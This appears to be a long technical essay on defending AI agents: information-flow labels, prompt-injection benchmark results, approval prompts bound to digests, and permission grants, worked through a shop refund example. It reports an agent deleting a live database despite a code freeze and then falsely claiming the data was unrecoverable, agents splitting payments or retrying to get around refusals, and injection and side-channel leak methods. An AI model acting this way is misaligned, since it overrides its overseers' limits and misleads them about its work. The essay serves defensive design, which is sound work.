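To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a secret folder that contained access keys, a database and confidential documents. They tested each model in two modes, one with the secrets in the wrapper and one with the secrets in plain text. For each mode, they combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections. They added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, directly or by posing as someone with authority, which brought the total to 131 trials per model in each mode. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

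| Model | Leak-free, with wrapper | Leak-free, plain text | Tasks solved, with wrapper | Tasks solved, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

(The shares of tasks solved leave out the 11 malicious requests, which had no correct answer.)

Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials, both after a user posed as someone with authority. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 11 trials, and eight of those involved malicious requests from the user. Training had made Claude much more careful than MiniMax, but the wrapper protected both equally well.

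The higher success rate with the wrapper may be misleading. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude lost points in plain-text mode because it ran out of time or turns, or stopped to warn the user about an injection. The absence of leaks in 131 trials is encouraging, but the developers wrote the attacks and fixed the set in advance. A better reason to trust the wrapper is that the compiler rejects a whole class of programs, whoever asks for them. This still depends on the compiler, the library and the trusted model working correctly.

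### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, allows a rough comparison of the two systems. It simulates an agent that handles banking, office work, Slack messages or travel bookings while it reads text with hostile instructions. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT with the two models below and give these figures for CaMeL alongside their own:

| Model and domain | CaMeL, tasks solved | CaMeL, successful attacks | TACIT, tasks solved | TACIT, successful attacks |
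|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, banking | 52.8% | 0 of 144 | 56.9% | 0 of 144 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, office | 53.8% | 0 of 574 | 50.5% | 0 of 574 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Slack | 48.6% | 0 of 105 | 40.0% | 0 of 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 1.4% | 0 of 140 | 64.3% | 0 of 140 |
| o4-mini-high, banking | 62.5% | 1 of 144 | 59.0% | 0 of 144 |
| o4-mini-high, office | 81.4% | 0 of 574 | 52.9% | 0 of 574 |
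| o4-mini-high, Slack | 68.6% | 0 of 105 | 47.6% | 0 of 105 |
| o4-mini-high, travel | 74.3% | 0 of 140 | 68.6% | 1 of 140 |

TACIT and CaMeL each let through one of 1,926 attacks. TACIT's failure was arguably a scoring error, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that named the attacker's hotel. Odersky and colleagues say the two systems solved comparable shares of the tasks. That seems generous to TACIT when the model is o4-mini-high, since CaMeL then did better in all four domains and solved 28.5 percentage points more of the office tasks. But with Gemini, CaMeL solved almost none of the travel tasks.

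Part of CaMeL's security comes from having the model write the program before it reads any hostile text, not from its labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking domain. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program first nearly always stops the attack without any policy.

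They also ran CaMeL on banking tasks with its policies off and on. With the policies off, it solved 66.7% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5, and five of 622 completed attack runs (0.8%) succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in 588 completed runs, but CaMeL solved only 37.5% of tasks with either model, a drop of nearly half. I would still keep the policies for anything that moves money, because a real attacker can choose the attacks that fit the user's task.

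Other researchers measured similar losses when they compared CaMeL with their own systems. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. In *Kairos* (2026), one agent solved 87.0% of harmless tasks without any defence, but 40.4% with CaMeL and its policies on. These teams had to adapt CaMeL or run it with models they chose, so its developers might have achieved better results.

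The loss occurs outside CaMeL too. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also uses a compiler to check an agent's programs, including how data flows through them. According to Garby and colleagues, turning on that system's policies reduced the number of Slack tasks it solved from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL solved 7 under the same conditions. Many of the lost tasks require sending data somewhere that no secure policy would allow.

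### The work of labelling

Labels protect data only if people assign the first ones correctly. TACIT wraps only files from folders that someone has marked as classified. If a clerk saves a customer list in another folder, it is not wrapped, so the compiler will let a program send it anywhere.

Labels also have to be detailed enough to distinguish between parts of a record. If the whole order has one label, a program allowed to give a carrier the delivery address is also allowed to give it the prices. Separate labels for each field avoid this, but they mean more rules to write and check.

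Language models make this harder because they process their whole context as one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests assigning labels along existing boundaries, such as those between messages. But if a model reads several messages and writes an answer, nobody can tell which message influenced which sentence, so the safe choice is to give the answer the labels of all the messages.

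Suppose a shop uses a model to read 50 customers' complaints and write a weekly summary. Each complaint has a label listing who may receive it, which is the staff and the customer who wrote it. The summary's label is the intersection of the 50 lists, so it correctly allows only the staff. But if the model also drafts a reply to one customer in the same context, the reply gets the same label, and the policy blocks the shop from sending it to the customer. When this happens throughout a system, nearly every value has every label, and the labels no longer help. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls this "label explosion". The shop can avoid it here by using a fresh context for each reply.

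An organisation can also add labels gradually. *APPA* (2026) gives partial labels to the results of tools that nobody has described yet, and resolves them later through steps an administrator has registered. It completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks in its tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs under the policies tested.

The refund program hardly needs labels because it reads a few numbers about one order and its main output is an amount in cents. Labels are more useful for a program that reads confidential text and writes to several people, such as one that answers complaints.

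### Deciding what may leave

A strict policy would block even the refund, because the amount comes from a confidential order and has to reach the payment company. Someone has to approve the release of that amount. The shop's developers do this once, when they write `refund(cents)`. Their decision is easy to review because the broker releases a whole number within a fixed range to one known recipient.

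Free text such as a receipt is harder to release safely, because the program can put any data it has read into it. The broker could build the receipt from a template and let the program supply only the amount. If the program must write the text, a person can check it first, although people who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them.

A similar decision arises when untrusted data must influence an action. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can "endorse" a value, or declare it trustworthy enough for a certain use. Randori writes the endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data, so hostile text in that data can't cause the agent to add one. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori solved 75% of the banking tasks with endorsements and 62.5% without them. With MiMo-v2.5, it solved 64.6% and 54.2%.

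Two of 1,296 attack runs against Randori succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Labels can show that the instruction came from a file, but not whether a bill is genuine. The shop avoids this problem by taking the list of returned items from its staff, not from the return form.

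### Leaks that the labels miss

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose a flag starts as "no", and the program changes it to "yes" only if an order costs more than 100 euros. If the flag is still "no" at the end, it reveals that the order cost 100 euros or less, even though the program never assigned the flag a new value. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses this kind of leak because it labels only the assignments it executes. TACIT's compiler avoids the leak because the result of a function passed to `map` stays in the container whichever branch the function takes.

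A refusal can also leak information, because a program can be written so that the policy blocks it only when a secret has a certain value. One refusal reveals one bit, which most systems allow. But CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside its interpreter, where nothing tracks what earlier attempts revealed, so the bits can add up. Garby and colleagues designed their own language to close such gaps and checked its guarantees with a proof assistant. Neither those proofs nor TACIT's guarantees cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

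*SoK* (2026) says CaMeL's remaining limits include side channels and combinations of data flows that the policy permits individually. For example, a policy could let a carrier learn a customer's address and a supplier learn what the customer bought. If the carrier and the supplier are the same company, it can use the order number to match the address to the purchase.

The shop can slow these leaks by limiting how often a program may run or retry. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so a program that leaks one bit per run would need more than 50 runs to reveal it. The refund program can't leak the card number, because `readOrder` doesn't return it.

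## Approval: what a person is asked to authorise

A program may refund up to 100 euros without asking anyone, so the 162 euros on order 4417 need a manager's approval. How well she can judge the refund depends on the question she sees. If the shop restricts the process, the question is about a connection:

`Allow refund.py to connect to payments.example?`

If the program goes through the broker, the question is about a refund:

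`Refund 162.00 euros to customer 2081 for two returned items?`

Both approvals can lead to the same payment, but the connection request gives the manager almost nothing to check. Like an allowlist, it is the same whether the program refunds 162 euros or 16,200. Since every refund program needs the connection, she will approve it either way.

To check the refund request, she can look up whether two items came back, what the customer paid for them, and whether this customer returns unusually many orders. She can also refuse this refund without stopping any other. She can't tell whether the parcel held the right items, so she still relies on the staff who opened it.

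Auth0, which sells login and authorisation software, gives a similar example in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026). A support agent has the broad permission `billing:write`, and when a user asks for a full refund of a 10,000-dollar order, the agent pays it. Under Auth0's proposal, the approver gets a phone message that names the amount, the customer and the order, and the agent receives a token for that refund only after she agrees.

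Most prompts in today's products are closer to the connection request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), they usually show one raw command line, from which the user learns very little. It can also be unclear from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports in that study, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this one. In about 80 others, actions ran without a prompt, for example because the user had switched prompts off.

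### How people answer prompts about commands

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands, and users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The share had risen to 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

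Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test this directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a developer would at work, but that doesn't explain why the refusal rate fell as sessions went on.

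The decline is an example of habituation. The user learns from each harmless prompt that "yes" is the right answer and the quickest way to continue, so she reads the next one less carefully. When a harmful command appears, it looks like all the others. Additional prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product should not treat them as a sign of growing trust.

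One remedy is to ask less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without a prompt, and the user decides only about the rest. The figure comes from Anthropic's own staff and doesn't measure whether accidents became more or less common.

### Automatic reviewers

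Anthropic's other remedy was to have a model review the actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The classifier's input excludes the agent's explanations, because they might sway it towards a bad decision.

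In Anthropic's first evaluation, the classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions, such as deleting remote branches when the user had only asked the agent to clean up old ones. That figure comes from 52 real cases, so one case changes it by about two percentage points. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In the later experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers stopped.

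When the classifier failed, it had usually identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a shared project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used requests that left the scope or the risk unclear and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Unmonitored file edits were a major reason. Willison objects that a model's decisions are not deterministic, and he trusts a sandbox with fixed rules far more.

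An automatic reviewer is a useful extra check for a shop, and it could well flag a program that pays 16,200 euros. But it can't detect that the staff received two items, not three, unless it has the shop's records. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### One approval for many later runs

Many products offer an "always allow" button that spares the user later prompts. NVIDIA's AI Red Team says products should never store approvals for actions that break a sandbox's limits. Suppose a user approves an agent's legitimate edit to `.zshrc`, the terminal's startup file. If the product remembers the approval, an injected instruction can later make the agent add malicious code to the file without asking the user.

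The same would happen in the shop if the manager chose "always allow" for `payments.example`. She would have order 4417 in mind, but her approval would cover every later refund, including refunds made by programs the agent had not yet written.

Asking every time can train users to approve out of habit, so NVIDIA also recommends rules that keep prompts rare. An organisation first blocks access to critical files, and no approval can override that block. It then allows ordinary work in the project folder and a short list of specific exceptions. The user sees a prompt only for other actions.

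### Approving one exact refund

Even an approval for a single task may be too broad if it names a goal and leaves the agent to choose the action. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts a July 2025 accident at SaaStr, a business that was building software with Replit's agent. Despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a destructive database change on the live system and deleted records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Nobody had seen the exact change before it ran. The agent then falsely claimed that the data could not be restored.

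The slides replace general consent with a procedure for one exact action. In the shop, the trusted broker would carry it out like this:

1. **Prepare.** The broker writes down the complete refund without paying it.
2. **Validate.** It checks that the fields make sense, the order exists, and the shop's rules allow such a refund at all.
3. **Approve.** The manager sees the terms, and the broker ties her decision to a digest of them.
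4. **Recheck.** Just before payment, the broker confirms that nothing relevant has changed.
5. **Execute once.** It pays and marks the approval as used.
6. **Keep a receipt.** It records who approved which terms and what the payment service did.

For order 4417, the broker could prepare this record:

```json
{
  "operation": "refund",
  "order": 4417,
  "customer": 2081,
  "returnedItems": [2, 3],
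  "cents": 16200,
  "payTo": "original card",
  "alreadyRefunded": 0
}
```

A digest is a short code that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a text. Changing a single character changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text with the same digest. The broker has to write the fields in a fixed order and format, because otherwise the same refund could produce two digests.

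The `pay` function of an `ApprovedRefund` could then look like this:

```js
async pay() {
  await checkAmount(this.job, this.cents);
  const current = await describeRefund(this.job, this.cents);
  if (Date.now() > this.approval.expiresAt ||
      digest(current) !== this.approval.digest) {
    throw new Error("This approval is no longer valid");
  }
  await useOnce(this.approval.id, this.job.orderId, this.cents);
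  return payOriginalCard(this.job.orderId, this.cents);
}
```

`describeRefund` rebuilds the record from the shop's current data. `useOnce` throws an error if the program has already used the approval, and otherwise adds the refund to the order's total. As with smaller refunds, the checks and the update of the total must run as one uninterrupted step.

The expiry time limits how long an unused approval stays valid. UT Austin's example allows 15 minutes. The shop might allow a few hours if its programs often wait for other work, since the broker rechecks the order anyway. The request to the manager also needs a time limit. If she has gone home, the broker must treat her silence as a refusal. (The expiry of a program's whole grant is a separate setting.)

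For the receipt, the broker should store the payment service's reference number and the amount the service reports. The program's own account of what happened is not evidence, as the Replit case shows.

Banks already work in a similar way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites European rules for remote payments that require a customer's approval to be tied to the amount and payee she sees. If either changes, the approval becomes invalid.

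Agent software often lacks this link. Kodathala and colleagues tested approval mechanisms in popular agent frameworks. In four of the eight mechanisms where they could measure this, someone could change the action after the user had approved it. They also built a gateway that binds each approval to a digest and executes only the action it has stored. In their simulations, swapping the action or reusing an approval always worked when the approval named only a run or a session, and never worked against the gateway.

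### Who approves, and who writes the request

Separation of duties means that nobody can both request a payment and approve it. The clerk can't approve the refund she started, and neither can the program or the agent that wrote the program. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

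The broker should therefore send its request to the manager directly and accept only an answer from her own account. If the answer passed through the program, the program could write "approved" itself. The shop also has to control who can register as an approver.

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built prompts the user to sign the digest with a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone. In their tests, using the phone gave no measurable protection beyond that of a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. But they did not simulate an attack on that machine's screen, which a separate phone should help against. The signature also lets an outsider verify later that someone approved those exact terms with the user's key.

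UT Austin recommends that two people approve irreversible actions, such as deleting data. The shop could apply this to refunds above 500 euros, which a manager may not approve alone.

The broker must also write the text that the manager reads. In the earlier design, `askManager` took a `reason` from the program. A mistaken or hostile program could write "Customer returned all three items, as agreed with the store manager", and the manager might approve the refund because of that sentence.

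Kodathala and colleagues measured how much an approver's decision depends on the source of the text it reads. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. The agent's description mentions only the boss, while a card that trusted code builds from the actual email lists both recipients. The researchers gave both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

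The models refused 30% of all the attacks in the test when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a manager would notice such an attack.

A trusted card may not help if the agent's explanation appears beside it. For a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the card and the explanation, as often as with the explanation alone. Without the explanation, 5% succeeded. The shop should drop `reason`, or let the program choose from a fixed list. The manager's request could then read:

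```text
Refund 162.00 euros to customer 2081
Order 4417, to the card that paid
Returned: 2 of 3 items (paid 54.00 and 108.00)
Refunded so far on this order: 0.00
```

Every line comes from the shop's records. A digest alone would be useless to the manager, because nobody can read the details of a refund from 64 letters and digits. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes this problem in cryptocurrency wallets, where software can verify a signature even when the signer had little idea what it authorised.

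### Two refunds of 81 euros

Suppose the program never asks the manager and pays the 162 euros in two parts:

```js
await job.refund(8100);
await job.refund(8100);
```

The result depends on what the limit of 100 euros applies to:

| Request | Limit per refund | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| First 81 euros | 81 is below 100, so the broker pays | The total is 81, so the broker pays |
| Second 81 euros | 81 is below 100, so the broker pays | The total would be 162, so the broker refuses and the program has to ask the manager |

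If the limit applies to each refund, the customer receives 162 euros without a manager seeing the case. The refund passes `checkAmount` because the shop owes this amount according to its records. But the clerk may have entered a return that never arrived, and a manager's review would have been the shop's chance to notice.

A program can split a payment without hostile intent. An agent whose request for 162 euros has failed may look for another way to finish its task. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* saw something similar when an agent carried on with a different approach after the practitioner had refused several requests.

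The broker has to store the total with the order. If it kept a separate total for each program, the agent could start a second program and get another 100 euros. The total should also include refunds that people make by hand. Kodathala and colleagues found that the reference software for Google's Agent Payments Protocol accepts two payments that each fit the budget but together exceed it, unless the developer stores what the agent has already spent.

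A limit per order doesn't stop a program template from paying 100 euros on each of 50 orders. To prevent that, the shop also needs a limit on the total, for instance per clerk per day. By default, the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues requires a new approval once a user's actions, excluding reads, reach five or total 200 dollars within ten minutes.

When the broker asks the manager to approve the second refund of 81 euros, the request should include the total for the order. "Refund 81 euros?" looks minor, so the broker should write "Refund another 81 euros, for a total of 162 on this order?"

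Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether such context helps. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file that it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine, and the problem is visible only in the file's history. The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests:

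| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the facts produced most of the improvement. Stating their combined effect seemed to help further, but with 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The combined effect is still worth stating for the shop because it adds only one line.

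### When the order changes after approval

Suppose the manager approves the refund of 162 euros at 14:00. At 14:10, a colleague answers a phone call from the same customer and refunds the 54-euro item by hand. At 14:20, the program calls `pay`. `checkAmount` finds that the shop now owes only 108 euros and stops the payment.

The digest would have stopped it too. When the broker rebuilds the record, `alreadyRefunded` is 5,400 cents instead of 0, so the new digest doesn't match the one the manager approved. Changes that don't affect the amount also invalidate the approval, such as when staff correct the list of returned items.

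The program can ask again, this time for 108 euros. That is less than the manager approved, but the broker shouldn't pay it under the old approval. She approved a refund on an order that had no other refunds, and she may want to find out why two people are handling it. UT Austin's rule is to stop and prepare a new action whenever the facts have changed.

To pay the customer 150 euros instead, the program also has to make a new request, because `pay` takes no amount. An agent that works through a website has no such function, and the page could alter the payment after the user clicks "approve". *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a safeguard in which trusted software records the recipient and the amount at approval, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and cancels the action if they differ.

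The designer has to choose the record's fields carefully. If the record included the customer's phone number, a harmless change to that number would cancel the approval, and the manager would have to read the same request twice.

### Where a fixed rule should decide

Human approval adds little when software can decide from known facts, as the broker does with the card and the amount owed. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, software that blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone cut runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

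A fixed rule is also better when the person lacks the knowledge to judge a request. Anthropic therefore wants administrators to set a boundary that office workers cannot override. Another sign that a fixed rule would be better is that people approve a prompt without reading it. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* treats this as a configuration fault and advises users to correct the rule.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for these decisions. The system first applies rules that forbid an action, then rules that allow one, and sends only the remaining cases to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo it. For the shop, this could give:

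| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refund to a different card, or of more than the customer paid | The broker always refuses |
| Reading order 4417 | The broker allows it |
| Refunds of up to 100 euros in total on the order | The broker pays |
| Refunds of more than 100 and up to 500 euros in total | A manager decides |
| Refunds above 500 euros in total | Two people decide |

If the manager approves nearly every refund between 100 and 150 euros, the shop might raise the program's limit to 150. But she may have stopped reading the requests before approving them, so someone should check a sample of those refunds before the shop raises the limit.

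### Business prompts tire people too

Clear language does not guarantee careful decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance for four plainly worded categories, such as "spend money" and "delete something", choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

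The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in their group, which shows that people approve excessive requests even when they can understand them. This group saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve every action (an average of 10.9 instead of 18), but the share of excessive actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. The study doesn't establish why, because the designs differed in several ways, and nobody had real money at stake.

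There is some evidence that people look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. But users may reject a plan just because they want to improve it, so the higher rate is only weak evidence that they would notice a harmful one.

The objection is a good reason to keep requests rare, which is easier with business operations. A shop with 200 returns a day might have ten above 100 euros. The manager can review ten refunds properly, but approving connections would mean answering the same question 200 times. The broker should also limit how many requests a program can make, since repeated requests may eventually get a careless approval. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, such flooding always succeeded without limits and still succeeded in roughly half of the trials with them.

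The shop can measure its manager's attention the way Anthropic measured its testers'. The broker occasionally sends her a request with an obvious error, such as a refund for an item that nobody returned, and records whether she refuses it. If she approves it, the broker doesn't carry it out.

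## Writing, narrowing and withdrawing a grant

At 13:30, the clerk asks for the refund on order 4417, and the agent writes the program. Before the program starts, trusted code has to collect everything the program may do in one record, its grant. In full, the grant could be:

```yaml
grant: refund-4417-a
purpose: Refund the returned items on order 4417
requested_by: support clerk 12
template: refund, version 3
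program: sha256:9f2c...07e1

order: 4417
operations:
  readOrder:
    fields: [discountPercent, cents, returned]
  refund:
    pay_to: original card
    max_total_cents: 10000
  askManager:
    max_total_cents: 50000
    max_requests: 3
operations_close_on: refund_complete

process:
  network: broker only
  files: none
  cpu_seconds: 2
  memory_mb: 256

may_delegate: [readOrder]
expires: 2026-10-07 18:00
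```

The clerk's request supplies the purpose and the order number. The `program` line identifies one exact version of the code. The broker enforces the limits under `operations`, and the sandbox enforces those under `process`. The operations close when the shop owes nothing more for the returned items or at 18:00, whichever comes first.

Most of these lines are the same for every refund, so they come from a template that the shop reviewed once. Writing that template is harder, and so is writing a grant for a task that has no template yet.

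### Four sources for a first draft

A person can write the draft. For *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers read the code of 48 MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools to agents, and listed the permissions each server needs. This took them eight hours each, or about 20 minutes of work per server, which is practical for a template but not for every run.

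People also leave out permissions that the work requires. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, invented a company with six departments and used its written policy to decide which permissions each department's agents could ever hold. A language model then wrote 600 plausible requests from employees, 46 of which needed a permission that the department lacked. For example, the finance department had no access to the issue tracker it needed.

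Software can also derive a draft from the program's source code. Bühler and colleagues built an agent that reads a server's code and documentation and selects permissions from a fixed list, such as reading files, running commands or using the network. A small model writes five drafts, and a larger one merges them and removes permissions that seem unnecessary. They ran the agent on 296 popular servers. When the user starts a server, she adds details such as which folder it may read.

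Such a draft describes what the code does, which may be more than the task needs. If the agent left the filter out of a query, an accurate draft would include every customer's orders. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. The shop should treat a draft from source code as a request and compare it with the template. Code that needs more than the template allows probably contains a mistake.

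A policy language allows more precise rules. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for them, which requires approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but adding permission to do that would also require approval.

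On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the ASB benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures measure protection against attacks, not whether each policy was as narrow as it could be. A rule that checks only the arguments of a single call can't keep a running total, so the shop would still need the broker to stop two refunds of 81 euros.

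The fourth source is a model's prediction. For each of the 600 requests, Noyan had a language model choose the permissions needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan plans to train a classifier on these labels, but the published results measure only the labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) evaluates a design that combines roles, policy and task context. It concludes that permissions for individual tasks are feasible but not yet ready for deployment.

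*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) describes PATH, a model that uses the user's profile instead of the task. It takes facts about a person, such as how much she trusts AI, and predicts which data she would always let an agent share. PATH also never grants a permission without the others it depends on. For example, if placing an order requires access to the shopping cart and the credit card, PATH grants permission to place the order only if it also grants access to both.

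Three of these tests compared a model's choices with people's:

| Source of the draft | Test set | Agreement with people | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 48 servers, 816 decisions | 96.5% of decisions; 28 of 48 drafts identical | 6 permissions too many, 23 too few |
| The task | 60 requests, 688 decisions | 97.1% of decisions; 68.3% of requests entirely right | 1.3% over-granting, 8.1% under-granting |
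| The user's profile | 51 people | AUC of 0.677 | F1 score of 0.406 |

The first two sources look better than they are, because most permissions obviously don't apply to a given task. Noyan's requests typically need two to four of the 15 permissions, so a model that refused every permission would still be right about three times out of four. The share of drafts with at least one error is more informative, and it was 42% for drafts from source code and 32% for drafts from the task.

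In both tests, the model withheld necessary permissions more often than it granted unnecessary ones. Noyan prefers this kind of error, because a missing permission only makes the agent worse at its task, while an extra one increases what an attacker can do. But the shop can't rely on models to err this way. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which frontier models both withheld necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones.

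PATH's results are much weaker. Its AUC of about 0.68 means it ranked a permission the person had given above one they hadn't in about 68% of pairs, where guessing would achieve 50%. Its F1 score reflects both permissions it wrongly granted and permissions it wrongly withheld. If these errors were equally common, about six in ten of the permissions PATH granted would be wrong. Its AUC on simulated users was about 0.90, so real people are evidently harder to predict. A model like this could suggest default settings, but it shouldn't issue grants.

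Human labels can be wrong too. Noyan's reviewer rechecked 20 disagreements with the model and attributed ten to human error, eight to the model and two to ambiguous requests. With these corrections, over-granting falls to 0.2% and under-granting to 4.4%, although the same person made both the labels and the corrections.

Bühler and colleagues also sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers. Their headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from this test, but 74% of the drafts got no reply, so the figure is based on about 21 of them. No developer reported a missing permission, whereas the researchers who wrote their own lists found 23 missing across 48 of those servers. Seeing a finished draft may discourage people from looking for gaps. To avoid this, Noyan's reviewer labelled each request before seeing the model's answer. The shop's developers could likewise write their template before seeing the model's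 draft.

Some tasks have no single smallest grant, because competing grants are each sufficient but authorise different operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports this for 29.8–33.3% of the tasks it examined in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. Microsoft's privilege scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints and one that reaches 355. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

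### The agent may request but not approve

The agent that wrote the refund program knows what the code needs, so it can fill in a request, but someone else has to approve it. If hostile text on the return form misled the agent into writing a harmful program, the same text can shape its explanation of why the program needs more access. Honest mistakes can also carry over into the request. An agent that wrongly believes it has to compare all orders will also believe it needs to read them.

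In Noyan's design, a classifier isolated from the agent reads the user's request. An attacker who can influence the text of the request could still mislead the classifier, so two fixed rules limit what it can grant. One sets a ceiling for the user's department, and the other forbids dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and sending external email. The shop's equivalent of the ceiling is the refund template combined with the clerk's own rights.

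*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly recommends that Progent use a separate model, isolated from the agent, to judge policy changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that the explanation given to the approver should come from trusted facts, as it does when the broker asks the manager to approve a single refund.

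### When the agent rewrites the program

Suppose the program fails at 13:40 because it can't handle a missing discount, and the agent writes a new version. If the grant applied to any program with the same name, an agent could get approval for a harmless program and then replace it. The loader, which starts the program, therefore checks the hash first:

```js
if (sha256(agentCode) !== grant.program) {
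  throw new Error("No grant for this version");
}
```

The loader has to run exactly the text it hashed. That text must include the program's libraries, because updating a library can change what the program does. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that stores a hash with the source of each tool an agent writes. The runtime also ties approvals to a hash of the task's permissions, so any later change to those permissions can be detected.

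Bühler and colleagues tested whether permissions drafted for harmless MCP servers would protect against malicious or vulnerable versions of them. They ran four such versions, and the sandbox blocked the two that tried to contact a new host. It didn't stop one that told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, or one with a flaw that let attackers inject database commands, because neither needed additional access.

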